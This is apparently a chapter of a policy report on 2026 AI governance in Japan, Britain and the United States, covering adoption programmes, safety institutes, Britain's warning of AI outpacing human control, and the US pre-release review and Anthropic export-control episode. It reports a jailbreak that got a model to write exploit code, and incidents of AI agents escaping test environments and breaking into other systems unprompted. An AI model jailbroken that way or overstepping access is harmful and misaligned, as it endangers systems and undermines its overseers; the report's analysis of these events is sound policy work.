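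The second part makes Japan's approach different from just building a national model, and more realistic for a country with a large role in the chip supply chain. The cabinet adopted the plan a month after the American order against Anthropic, though the plan doesn't mention the order.

Ministers have not resolved the conflict between strengthening cybersecurity and limiting dependence on foreign suppliers. They want to use the most capable frontier models to find weaknesses in government computer systems before attackers do, but those models are American. Using them for this purpose increases that dependence, at least until a Japanese model can do the same work.

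### GENAI

The government's most visible adoption project is GENAI, its own generative AI service for officials. The Digital Agency, the ministry responsible for government technology, runs it. According to the agency's *Government AI GENAI*, about 180,000 staff across all ministries and agencies should have access during fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. The wider pilot began this year.

GENAI started as a shared platform where officials could use generative AI and applications designed for administrative work. In October 2026 the agency announced tools for working with AI agents and published standards for governance, security and safety. At the end of that month it launched a prototype that helps officials draft ministers' answers to questions in parliament, a task that regularly keeps them working late into the night.

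The service uses more than one model. In October 2025 the agency announced that it would work with OpenAI. Two months later it invited Japanese developers to offer their own language models for a trial and added PLaMo Translate, a Japanese translation tool. It published the results of the call in March 2026, and in July officials began testing domestic models on a domestic cloud platform.

In the second plan, ministers presented GENAI as AI sovereignty in practice, because officials can choose between models and avoid relying too much on one supplier. This kind of sovereignty is relatively easy to achieve, but it protects the government only to the extent that Japanese models can do the work when an American one becomes unavailable. The trials should help show whether they can, if the agency publishes the models' results.

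In April 2026, the agency also released GENAI's code for anyone to use, partly so that local governments could adopt it. Many towns are losing residents and staff while their roads and water pipes need more repair, so they have more to gain from it than most ministries. Although the code is free, a town still has to pay for the models GENAI runs on and needs someone to maintain the system.

It is still unknown whether GENAI saves time. In August 2025, before the wider pilot, the agency published material on its own employees' use of generative AI, but its page on the service gives no usage results for the 180,000 people who can log in. The tool for parliamentary answers would be a good place to start measuring, because the agency could compare how many hours officials spend on an answer with and without it, and check how often they have to correct a draft.

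### J-AISI's structure and limits

The government set up J-AISI in February 2024. Its official tasks are to develop standards and methods for evaluating AI safety and to work with similar institutes abroad. It has published guides for people who test AI systems, and it leads work on joint testing in the international network of institutes.

Responsibility for J-AISI is spread widely. The Cabinet Office lists thirteen ministries and other government offices as participants, from the police to the agriculture ministry, along with five research and technology bodies. With so many involved, each can easily assume that another will act on a worrying test result. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, sits on the expert panel that advises the government on the Basic Plan, which gives the institute a direct say in AI policy. The panel's minutes from November 2025 list her under one of the participating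 bodies, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. She is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

J-AISI has no regulatory powers. It can't demand access to a model, block a release or punish a company that ignores its advice, and neither plan proposed to change that. Its influence therefore depends on how good its work is and how willing ministries are to use it.

Staffing is J-AISI's obvious weakness. In the first plan, the cabinet decided to double its workforce "immediately", using the British institute, with about 200 staff and an initial budget of about £100 million, as the benchmark. The July 2026 slides still listed the doubling as a plan. Neither plan gives J-AISI's current headcount, so the promise is hard to judge. Doubling would bring J-AISI level with the British institute only if it already had about 100 staff. In the second plan, the cabinet dropped the doubling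 target and wrote only that J-AISI should recruit more technical experts.

### New work for J-AISI

The second plan gives J-AISI considerably more demanding tasks than writing guides. It is to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, with particular attention to what they can do in a cyberattack. It is also to collect and share information from around the world about weaknesses in AI systems and incidents involving them, set up ways to share this information during a crisis, and help write safety guidelines for AI agents.

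Sharing information about incidents may be the most useful of these tasks for ordinary users of AI. If an agent at one hospital deletes records because of a hidden flaw, another hospital with the same agent needs to know that day. This only works if organisations report their failures, but the plan does not require them to, and a company that fears for its reputation may keep quiet.

The government also plans mechanisms for feeding J-AISI's test results into regulations, guidelines and the daily work of ministries, an aim repeated in the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). At present, no ministry has to respond when J-AISI finds a problem. With such mechanisms, if J-AISI found that hostile text in an email could make an agent leak files, for example, the Digital Agency might restrict agents in GENAI, and the financial regulator might warn banks.

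The idea is good because it would give J-AISI, which has no powers of its own, some influence over bodies that do. But the plan contains few details. Ministers did not set a deadline for ministries to reply to J-AISI's findings or require them to explain a failure to act. The government is relying on soft law even for its own departments. Under a related arrangement, the AI Strategic Headquarters gathers information about incidents and evaluations and encourages ministries to review their rules "voluntarily".

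Access to frontier models is a harder problem. The most important models for national security come mainly from American companies, and J-AISI has no legal means of seeing them before release. The government hopes to learn from the American and British institutes and to cooperate more with developers. That may work well while relations are good, but after June 2026 Japan can't assume that Washington will always let foreigners use the models, let alone test them early. J-AISI can examine released models and open-weight ones without anyone's permission, so it would be wise to build its skills on those first.

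### Is Japan catching up?

Japan is using much more AI than it did, but other countries have moved quickly too. In the second plan, ministers acknowledged that the gaps in use and private investment between Japan and other growing countries had widened by 2025. The government surveys in the Cabinet Office's slides show how that could happen while Japanese use was rising fast:

| Share using generative AI | Japan | Germany | United States | China |
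|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 9.1% | 34.6% | 46.3% | 56.3% |
| People, 2024 | 26.7% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Firms, 2023 | 46.8% | 72.7% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Firms, 2024 | 55.2% | 90.3% | 90.6% | 95.8% |

The share of Japanese people using AI almost tripled in a year, but the gap with the United States grew from 37 to 42 percentage points. Some of the growth may come from the wording, because the 2024 figures for people include anyone who had ever tried generative AI. Among firms, the gap with Germany grew from 26 to 35 points, while the gap with the United States shrank slightly. According to the second plan, large companies and research institutes are adopting AI fastest, and smaller firms and rural regions are behind.

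These figures don't show that the strategy has failed, because the surveys predate both plans and the AI Act, and the cabinet wrote the second plan only half a year after the first. The consumer survey of February 2026 is more encouraging. Among the 1,442 users questioned, 57% thought AI had improved their lives, and only 1.5% thought it had made them worse. But people may well have taken up AI because the products got better, particularly in Japanese, and would have done so without a plan.

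Most outside criticism concerns how the government will implement its plans. Daiwa Institute of Research (2026), a Japanese economic research firm, supported the direction of the first plan but doubted that its measures were concrete enough or that the government could carry them out fast enough. It expected preparing the data to take time. The second plan helps by naming the ministries responsible for each measure, but it contains hardly any deadlines or budgets.

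Companies also had little time to comment. In June 2026, the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for responses to the draft of the second plan, and asked for about a month. It had made the same complaint about the Article 13 guidelines. Such short comment periods may weaken the voluntary cooperation the government depends on, because companies are more likely to follow advice they have had time to read and correct.

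Digital Watch's *Japan plans large scale investment to boost AI capability* reports that critics of the first plan's draft also found its measures against misuse too vague. The adopted text did little to address this criticism, offering mainly studies, better police skills and support for technology that detects AI-generated content. The second plan is more specific. Officials are to explain how existing law protects people whose voices are copied without permission, and to consider whether the law needs to change. The plan also aims to make it easier for people harmed by AI to get advice, and the government is to help companies set up their own complaint systems. A voice actor whose voice is used in an advertisement without permission would have somewhere to ask for help, but may still need a lawyer to get the advertisement taken down.

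## How does Britain combine fast adoption with safety testing?

Britain mostly runs adoption and safety testing side by side. Ministers pay for training, business advice and data centres so that more people will use AI. UK AISI tests powerful models and tells the government what it finds. Britain has no general AI law to connect the two policies, so ministers link them by arguing that people will adopt AI only if they trust it. In November 2026 the institute warned that AI might outpace human control, and the prime minister had to decide how to respond.

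### The adoption strategy since 2025

The strategy started with the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, 50 recommendations that the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Clifford wanted more public computing power, better access to public data and the AI Growth Zones. He also urged public bodies to try AI products in small pilots and expand the ones that worked. A year later Kendall set the goal of making Britain the fastest adopter in the G7, which put more emphasis on the people and firms that use AI.

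That goal is hard to check. When Kendall repeated it in June 2026, she didn't say how the government would measure it. A country could be "fastest" because use is rising quickly from a low base, or because more of its firms use AI than anyone else's. As in Japan, a country's ranking may also depend on how a survey defines use.

Bridge AI, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers and gives them practical help, got £100 million, about half of the June package, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Its focus on British suppliers makes it partly an industrial policy, since the best product for a small manufacturer may well be American. Another £53 million was for new projects, including the expansion of a "Tech Town" programme that began in Barnsley. Each Growth Zone also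 gets £5 million to help nearby firms adopt AI and train their staff, so local people should benefit from more than the data centre.

Britain has more than five million private businesses, so £200 million comes to less than £40 each. The government therefore needs firms to learn from each other. It asked "AI champions" in eight priority industries to write adoption plans, and more than 30 large companies agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. That data could be the most useful part of the package if it covers failures as well as successes. The economist Simon Johnson is to chair a new institute that will track AI's effects on jobs and growth.

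### Delivery so far

| Promise | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train 10 million people by 2030, including 2 million in small and medium-sized firms | 1.7 million courses completed |
| Create jobs in AI Growth Zones | 15,000 jobs "being created" |
| Publish adoption plans for priority industries | Champions' reports published; ministers promised to consider the proposals |
| Set up the AI Growth Lab | Still needed a new law |
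| Become the fastest adopter in the G7 | No measure announced |

The training figure counts courses, so someone who takes three counts three times. The programme has therefore reached at most 17% of its target. Jobs "being created" may include some that don't exist yet, and plans for them can change, as when OpenAI withdrew from a planned campus.

Kendall also said the Regulatory Innovation Office, a new unit that helps products through approval, had sped up drone deliveries of blood at a London hospital and a trial of street-sweeping robots in Milton Keynes. Both projects sound worthwhile, but we can't learn much from them about the spread of generative AI.

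### How the AI Growth Lab would relax rules

The government proposed the Lab in October 2025. If an existing rule obstructed a company's AI product, the company could apply to test the product in real conditions. The Lab would suspend or alter the rule for that company for a limited time, under supervision, and ministers could make the change permanent if the test went well. They said some protections, including safety rules and workers' rights, would not be open to change.

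For example, if a rule required a qualified person to check every page of a routine property transfer, the Lab might let one firm check only a sample for six months and compare its error rate with that of firms still checking everything. The government would then have some evidence, which it usually lacks, for deciding whether to keep the rule.

The Lab needs legislation because ministers can't suspend an Act of Parliament by announcement. Kendall promised it in the Regulating for Growth Bill, which Parliament had not passed as of June 2026. The June package also included "Advisory Growth Labs", starting with legal services, where firms and regulators try out AI together and work out how to comply with existing rules. This may be enough for a law firm that is only unsure what the rules allow.

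### Why Britain has no general AI law

Britain regulates AI mainly according to what people use it for. A company that sells AI for reading hospital scans answers to the medicines regulator, and a bank that uses AI to approve loans answers to the financial regulator. The data protection regulator oversees how both handle personal records. The Conservative government chose this approach in a March 2023 white paper. It gave regulators five principles, including safety, fairness and a way to challenge decisions, and asked them to apply them under their existing powers.

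The government relied on existing regulators instead of a new AI law mainly because, as Ilott later said, the risks depend on the setting, so a regulator who knows that setting can best judge them. Ministers also worried that a law written so early would soon be out of date and would discourage start-ups. Both concerns were reasonable in early 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old.

The approach works less well for the companies that build the models. A hospital regulator can reject a bad diagnostic tool, but no regulator decides whether a frontier model is safe to train or release. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to fill this gap with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the party took office, there was still no bill. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written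 by a Labour supporter for LabourList, attributes the delay to "competing priorities".

Ministers do legislate against particular harms. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said the government would legislate "wherever necessary" but would also rely on scientific expertise and institutions such as UK AISI. This statement commits the government to very little, and calls for a wider bill have continued.

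Clifford's plan also asked regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI-driven growth, so officials meant to catch unsafe uses of AI would also have to show that they encourage its use.

### A research institute inside a ministry

UK AISI has always been part of a ministry, and it moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. No statute establishes it, so ministers can change its budget, leaders or remit without asking Parliament.

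In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and took bias out of its remit. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its staff were scientists who were "not looking into freedom of speech" but wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how people can control systems that don't, and how well AI can do AI research. It therefore kept the research that led to its most important warning so far.

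The AI Security Institute's findings reach ministers in several ways, some of them public, such as the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* noted that the report was not meant to make policy recommendations. This protects the institute from accusations of playing politics, but leaves others to work out what the government should do.

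Personal contact probably matters more. In August 2025 Jade Leung, then the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. She split her time between the jobs and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). An official with that access can explain an alarming test result to them the same afternoon. Narayan's seat at the Cabinet table gives the subject another advocate, though Burnham admitted he "had to be persuaded" to create the post, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports.

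### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute can also write to the prime minister directly. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The day after receiving it, Burnham read parts of the letter to Parliament's Liaison Committee and published it that afternoon.

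The directors' main concern was that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. At the extreme, this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement and the new system then does the same. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia summarized the evidence they cited. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year.

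The danger exists even without full automation. If agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, so governments may learn late what those models can do.

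The institute's own tests also suggested fast progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Over a year, the first rate gives a nearly threefold increase and the second more than a fivefold one. This is better evidence of fast progress than the companies' figures, which measure how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. But the tests concern hacking, while the letter's main claim is about AI research.

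The directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" about their conclusion, and that much of their data came from the companies' own estimates. Progress might slow because of shortages of computing power or training data, or because AI struggles to interpret ambiguous results. The directors were more certain that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

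As people repeated the warning, they left out some of its uncertainty. Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" aloud but added that recursive self-improvement seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that this was his own remark, although The Straits Times attributed it to the letter. He then said without qualification in a press release that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

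Burnham may still have been right to act before the evidence was conclusive, because a government that waits for proof could act too late. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports another of the letter's points, that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun.

### What Burnham did at home

Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, so the same ministers will consider both adoption and safety. He also asked AI companies to be open about risks and offered them independent testing by UK AISI, which is drafting voluntary standards for them. He wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027.

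The rest of Burnham's domestic response was about cyber defence. Three days before the hearing, attackers who appeared to be using AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution, so people couldn't make new claims or update existing ones online, but payments continued. Burnham said there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences.

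The government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would not automatically cover the government's own services, and ministers offered only an amendment committing them to review whether it should. That seems timid in the week when a benefits system went down. The latest Budget had already set aside £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

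These steps deal with criminals and hostile states that use AI, a danger the attack had just highlighted. They do much less about the letter's main concern, what happens inside the companies that build AI. Burnham asked for cooperation on that but imposed no new duty.

The letter also wasn't the only reason for his announcement. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that he told MPs some people in the AI labs thought "intervention is needed". The letter probably gave expert support to something Downing Street was already preparing. That is still influence, but it doesn't show that four pages from UK AISI can change government policy overnight.

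### Does trust connect adoption and safety?

Labour ministers have kept the view, set out in the AI Security Institute's founding paper, that safety work helps AI spread. Kyle said in Munich that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, and Kendall called trust "absolutely critical to adoption" when she promoted an £11 million fund for AI assurance. The institute's *Our Research Agenda* also presents work on security risks as necessary for public trust and safe adoption.

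Many critics accept this argument but think the government hasn't done enough to act on it. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI won't spread through the economy if people don't trust it. They said that recent incidents, in which AI agents escaped from test environments and got into government systems, had damaged that trust. They listed ten gaps in Britain's protections, including no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous system. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn UK AISI into a regulator.

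One weakness in the trust argument is that the institute's work addresses few of the public's worries. Kendall said that a clear majority of the public expects AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates or improves, and that only one in ten young people thinks its benefits will be shared fairly. Learning that a model passed a biological weapons test will do little to reassure a trainee accountant who fears for her job. The institute's work is more relevant to worries about security. A council that lets AI agents handle housing applications needs to know whether a stranger can trick them into leaking files, and the attack on the benefits system showed how quickly the public loses a service when its defences fail.

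Fast adoption and safety testing conflict most clearly in the government's dealings with AI companies. The government made a deal with Anthropic on AI in public services in February 2025 and included the company in a safety research partnership that July, as *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records. The letter gives official advice on a job at Anthropic for Sunak, who as prime minister founded UK AISI, which tests the company's models. In September 2026, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote a letter, published by UK Parliament, raising a similar concern about Clifford, who had accepted a global lobbying role. The government's agreement with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, also covers public services and builds on the company's research with UK AISI.

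None of this shows that anyone softened a test result, and the November letter suggests that the institute can still report bad news. The pressure is more likely to affect ministers, who want these companies to invest in Britain, supply its public services and let UK AISI test their models voluntarily. The institute briefly lost early access to American models in 2026. Ministers therefore have good reason to put off a law the companies might dislike.

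Burnham's committee could at least bring such conflicts into the open. If UK AISI finds a serious flaw in a model that the tax office is about to put on its helpline, the ministers responsible for the institute and the tax office will be able to discuss it at the committee. But no law requires the tax office to wait for the institute's tests.

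## How did the United States come to review AI models before release?

In July 2025, President Trump's administration published a national AI strategy that favoured speed and opposed regulation. Within a year, AI models had become so good at finding weaknesses in software that officials feared cyberattacks and wanted to examine the strongest models before release. Trump ordered a voluntary review in June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just launched. Officials finished the detailed rules for the review in August but have not published them.

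### The AI Action Plan

The strategy, called the AI Action Plan, described AI as a race for global dominance that America had to win. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

To speed up adoption, they wanted agencies to give AI tools and training to every federal employee whose work could benefit. They also proposed regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials like those planned for Britain's AI Growth Lab. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed one order to speed up federal permits for data centres and another to promote exports of complete packages of American technology, from chips to models and standards. The White House argues on its web page *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards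 and gain the economic rewards.

The plan treated regulation mainly as an obstacle. It proposed asking businesses which federal rules held AI back, and limiting AI funding for states whose laws might hinder the technology. But the administration also promised that July to work with companies on checking their models for national security risks, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. This looked like a minor item at the time.

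Agencies have since responded to the plan with new standards, grants, model evaluations and many requests for information. Much of this is preparation, and we can infer little from it about how many federal employees use AI.

### How the safety institute became CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute began with President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but kept the institute. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

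The rebranding changed the AI Safety Institute's language more than its work. Its main role stayed "more or less the same", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The renamed institute, CAISI, also continued to chair TRAINS, a group of government experts who test AI for national security risks. The group started in November 2024 and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

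The main changes were to CAISI's tasks. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The department also told it to compare American models with those of adversaries, track the use of foreign AI, and search adversaries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden features that make a system misbehave on a signal. For example, if an American bank builds its customer service on a free Chinese model, CAISI should know whether the model is safe to use.

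### Testing agreements with five developers

CAISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

Anthropic strongly influenced the timing. The month before, it had described a new model, Mythos, as far ahead of others in cybersecurity, which alarmed governments, banks and utilities.

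Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. If a model refuses every request, testers learn how well its safeguards work but not what it could do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

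The agreements have gaps. Meta, which also builds large models, was not among the five companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for members of Congress, points out that the original agreements didn't require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because of his own concerns about a similar policy, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). An earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days of access to their models. The version he signed on 2 June asked for 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

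Much of the order concerns defence against hackers. Trump told agencies to protect their own systems and gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. He also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, which makes the order partly an adoption policy.

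The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review itself, which works like this:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop classified benchmarks, meaning secret tests of how capable a model is in cyber operations. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides after consulting other officials.
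3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These organisations get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The reasoning behind early access is sound. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in hospital records software. If the software's maker gets the model a few weeks early, it can fix the flaw before criminals use the model to find it.

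The order is narrower and its timetable looser than most summaries suggest. Its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but dangerously good at biology could fall below the threshold. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how much longer the public has to wait.

Trump also included a disclaimer. Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI.

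### What is left to CAISI

The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. The NSA, the Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. CAISI keeps its unclassified tests, its agreements with developers and its voluntary guidance.

There is a case for giving the NSA the main role. It knows more about real cyberattacks than a standards agency does, already handles secrets, and has far more resources than CAISI. But the public learns less when an intelligence agency does the testing, and the order doesn't require the NSA's director to explain a decision.

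The halt in CAISI's publications may also date from June. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models days after Trump signed the order. If so, the ban had exceptions. NIST lists a published CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out two weeks after the order. Officials can probably approve a report on a Chinese model more easily than one that embarrasses an American company. By December the center was also inviting comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

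The center got its current name, CAISSI, from Executive Order 14434, the September order on the term "Super Intelligence". The order also led the Pentagon to rename its AI office in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). For now, the new term covers the same technology as "artificial intelligence".

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

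On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past them.

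Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards through prompting. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government heard about their report.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone.

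The two sides described the lead-up to the order differently. An unnamed White House official told Politico that it was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Politico also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because no company can yet build a jailbreak-proof model.

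Anthropic's main evidence was a comparison with older models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government has never published evidence to the contrary. Based on the public evidence, the Amazon finding was a poor reason to shut down a product worldwide.

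While Fable was offline, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

### How the models came back

The government relented in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, but officials could control who used it, whereas Fable was for anybody with an account. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear at the time what Anthropic had done to earn the partial approval.

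On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could restore the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order, while Mythos stayed limited to approved organisations.

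The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A developer who asks Fable to fix a bug may now get an answer from an older model. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of safeguards that another part of the same department had treated as a national security problem.

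Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for their research. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the problem was.

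An earlier dispute made the June order harder to judge. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The dispute was still in court that summer. No public evidence links it to the June order, but outsiders can't rule out a connection without published criteria.

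### The framework nobody outside can read

Trump's executive order gave officials until 1 August to write the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

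Lawmakers quickly objected to the administration's approach, calling it "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026). In September a group of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They supported safe innovation but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models.

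De Mooy proposed five questions that any developer, customer or member of Congress should be able to answer about such a review. The public answers are thin:

| Question | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Those above a secret threshold for cyber capability; the NSA's director decides |
| How long can it last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; no published rule on extensions |
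| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations; no published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No published procedure |
| What will the government tell the public? | No commitment to publish results or statistics |

The list of approved organisations could strongly affect adoption. A large bank on the list can use a new model to fix its systems weeks before a small competitor gets access to it. De Mooy calls this industrial policy without accountability, which seems fair as long as the small bank can't find out how to qualify.

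In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain had good reason to care because its institute temporarily lost early access to American models this year.

### The September accord and the October task force

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had broken into other companies' systems without being told to, a problem that the June order hardly covered. Amodei called for developers to pace their work on new models, and Altman and Musk backed the call. Trump blamed "negative forces" for such worries but invited the companies to the White House.

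In the voluntary White House accord, the companies agreed to evaluate their models internally, give their boards a role in oversight, and let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also promised to work on keeping their AI from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The June order addresses what people could do with a capable model, while the accord also covers what a model might do by itself. The value of the audits will depend on the auditors' access and independence.

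On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend policies on cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the government's main body for testing AI models.

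### Is this licensing without published rules?

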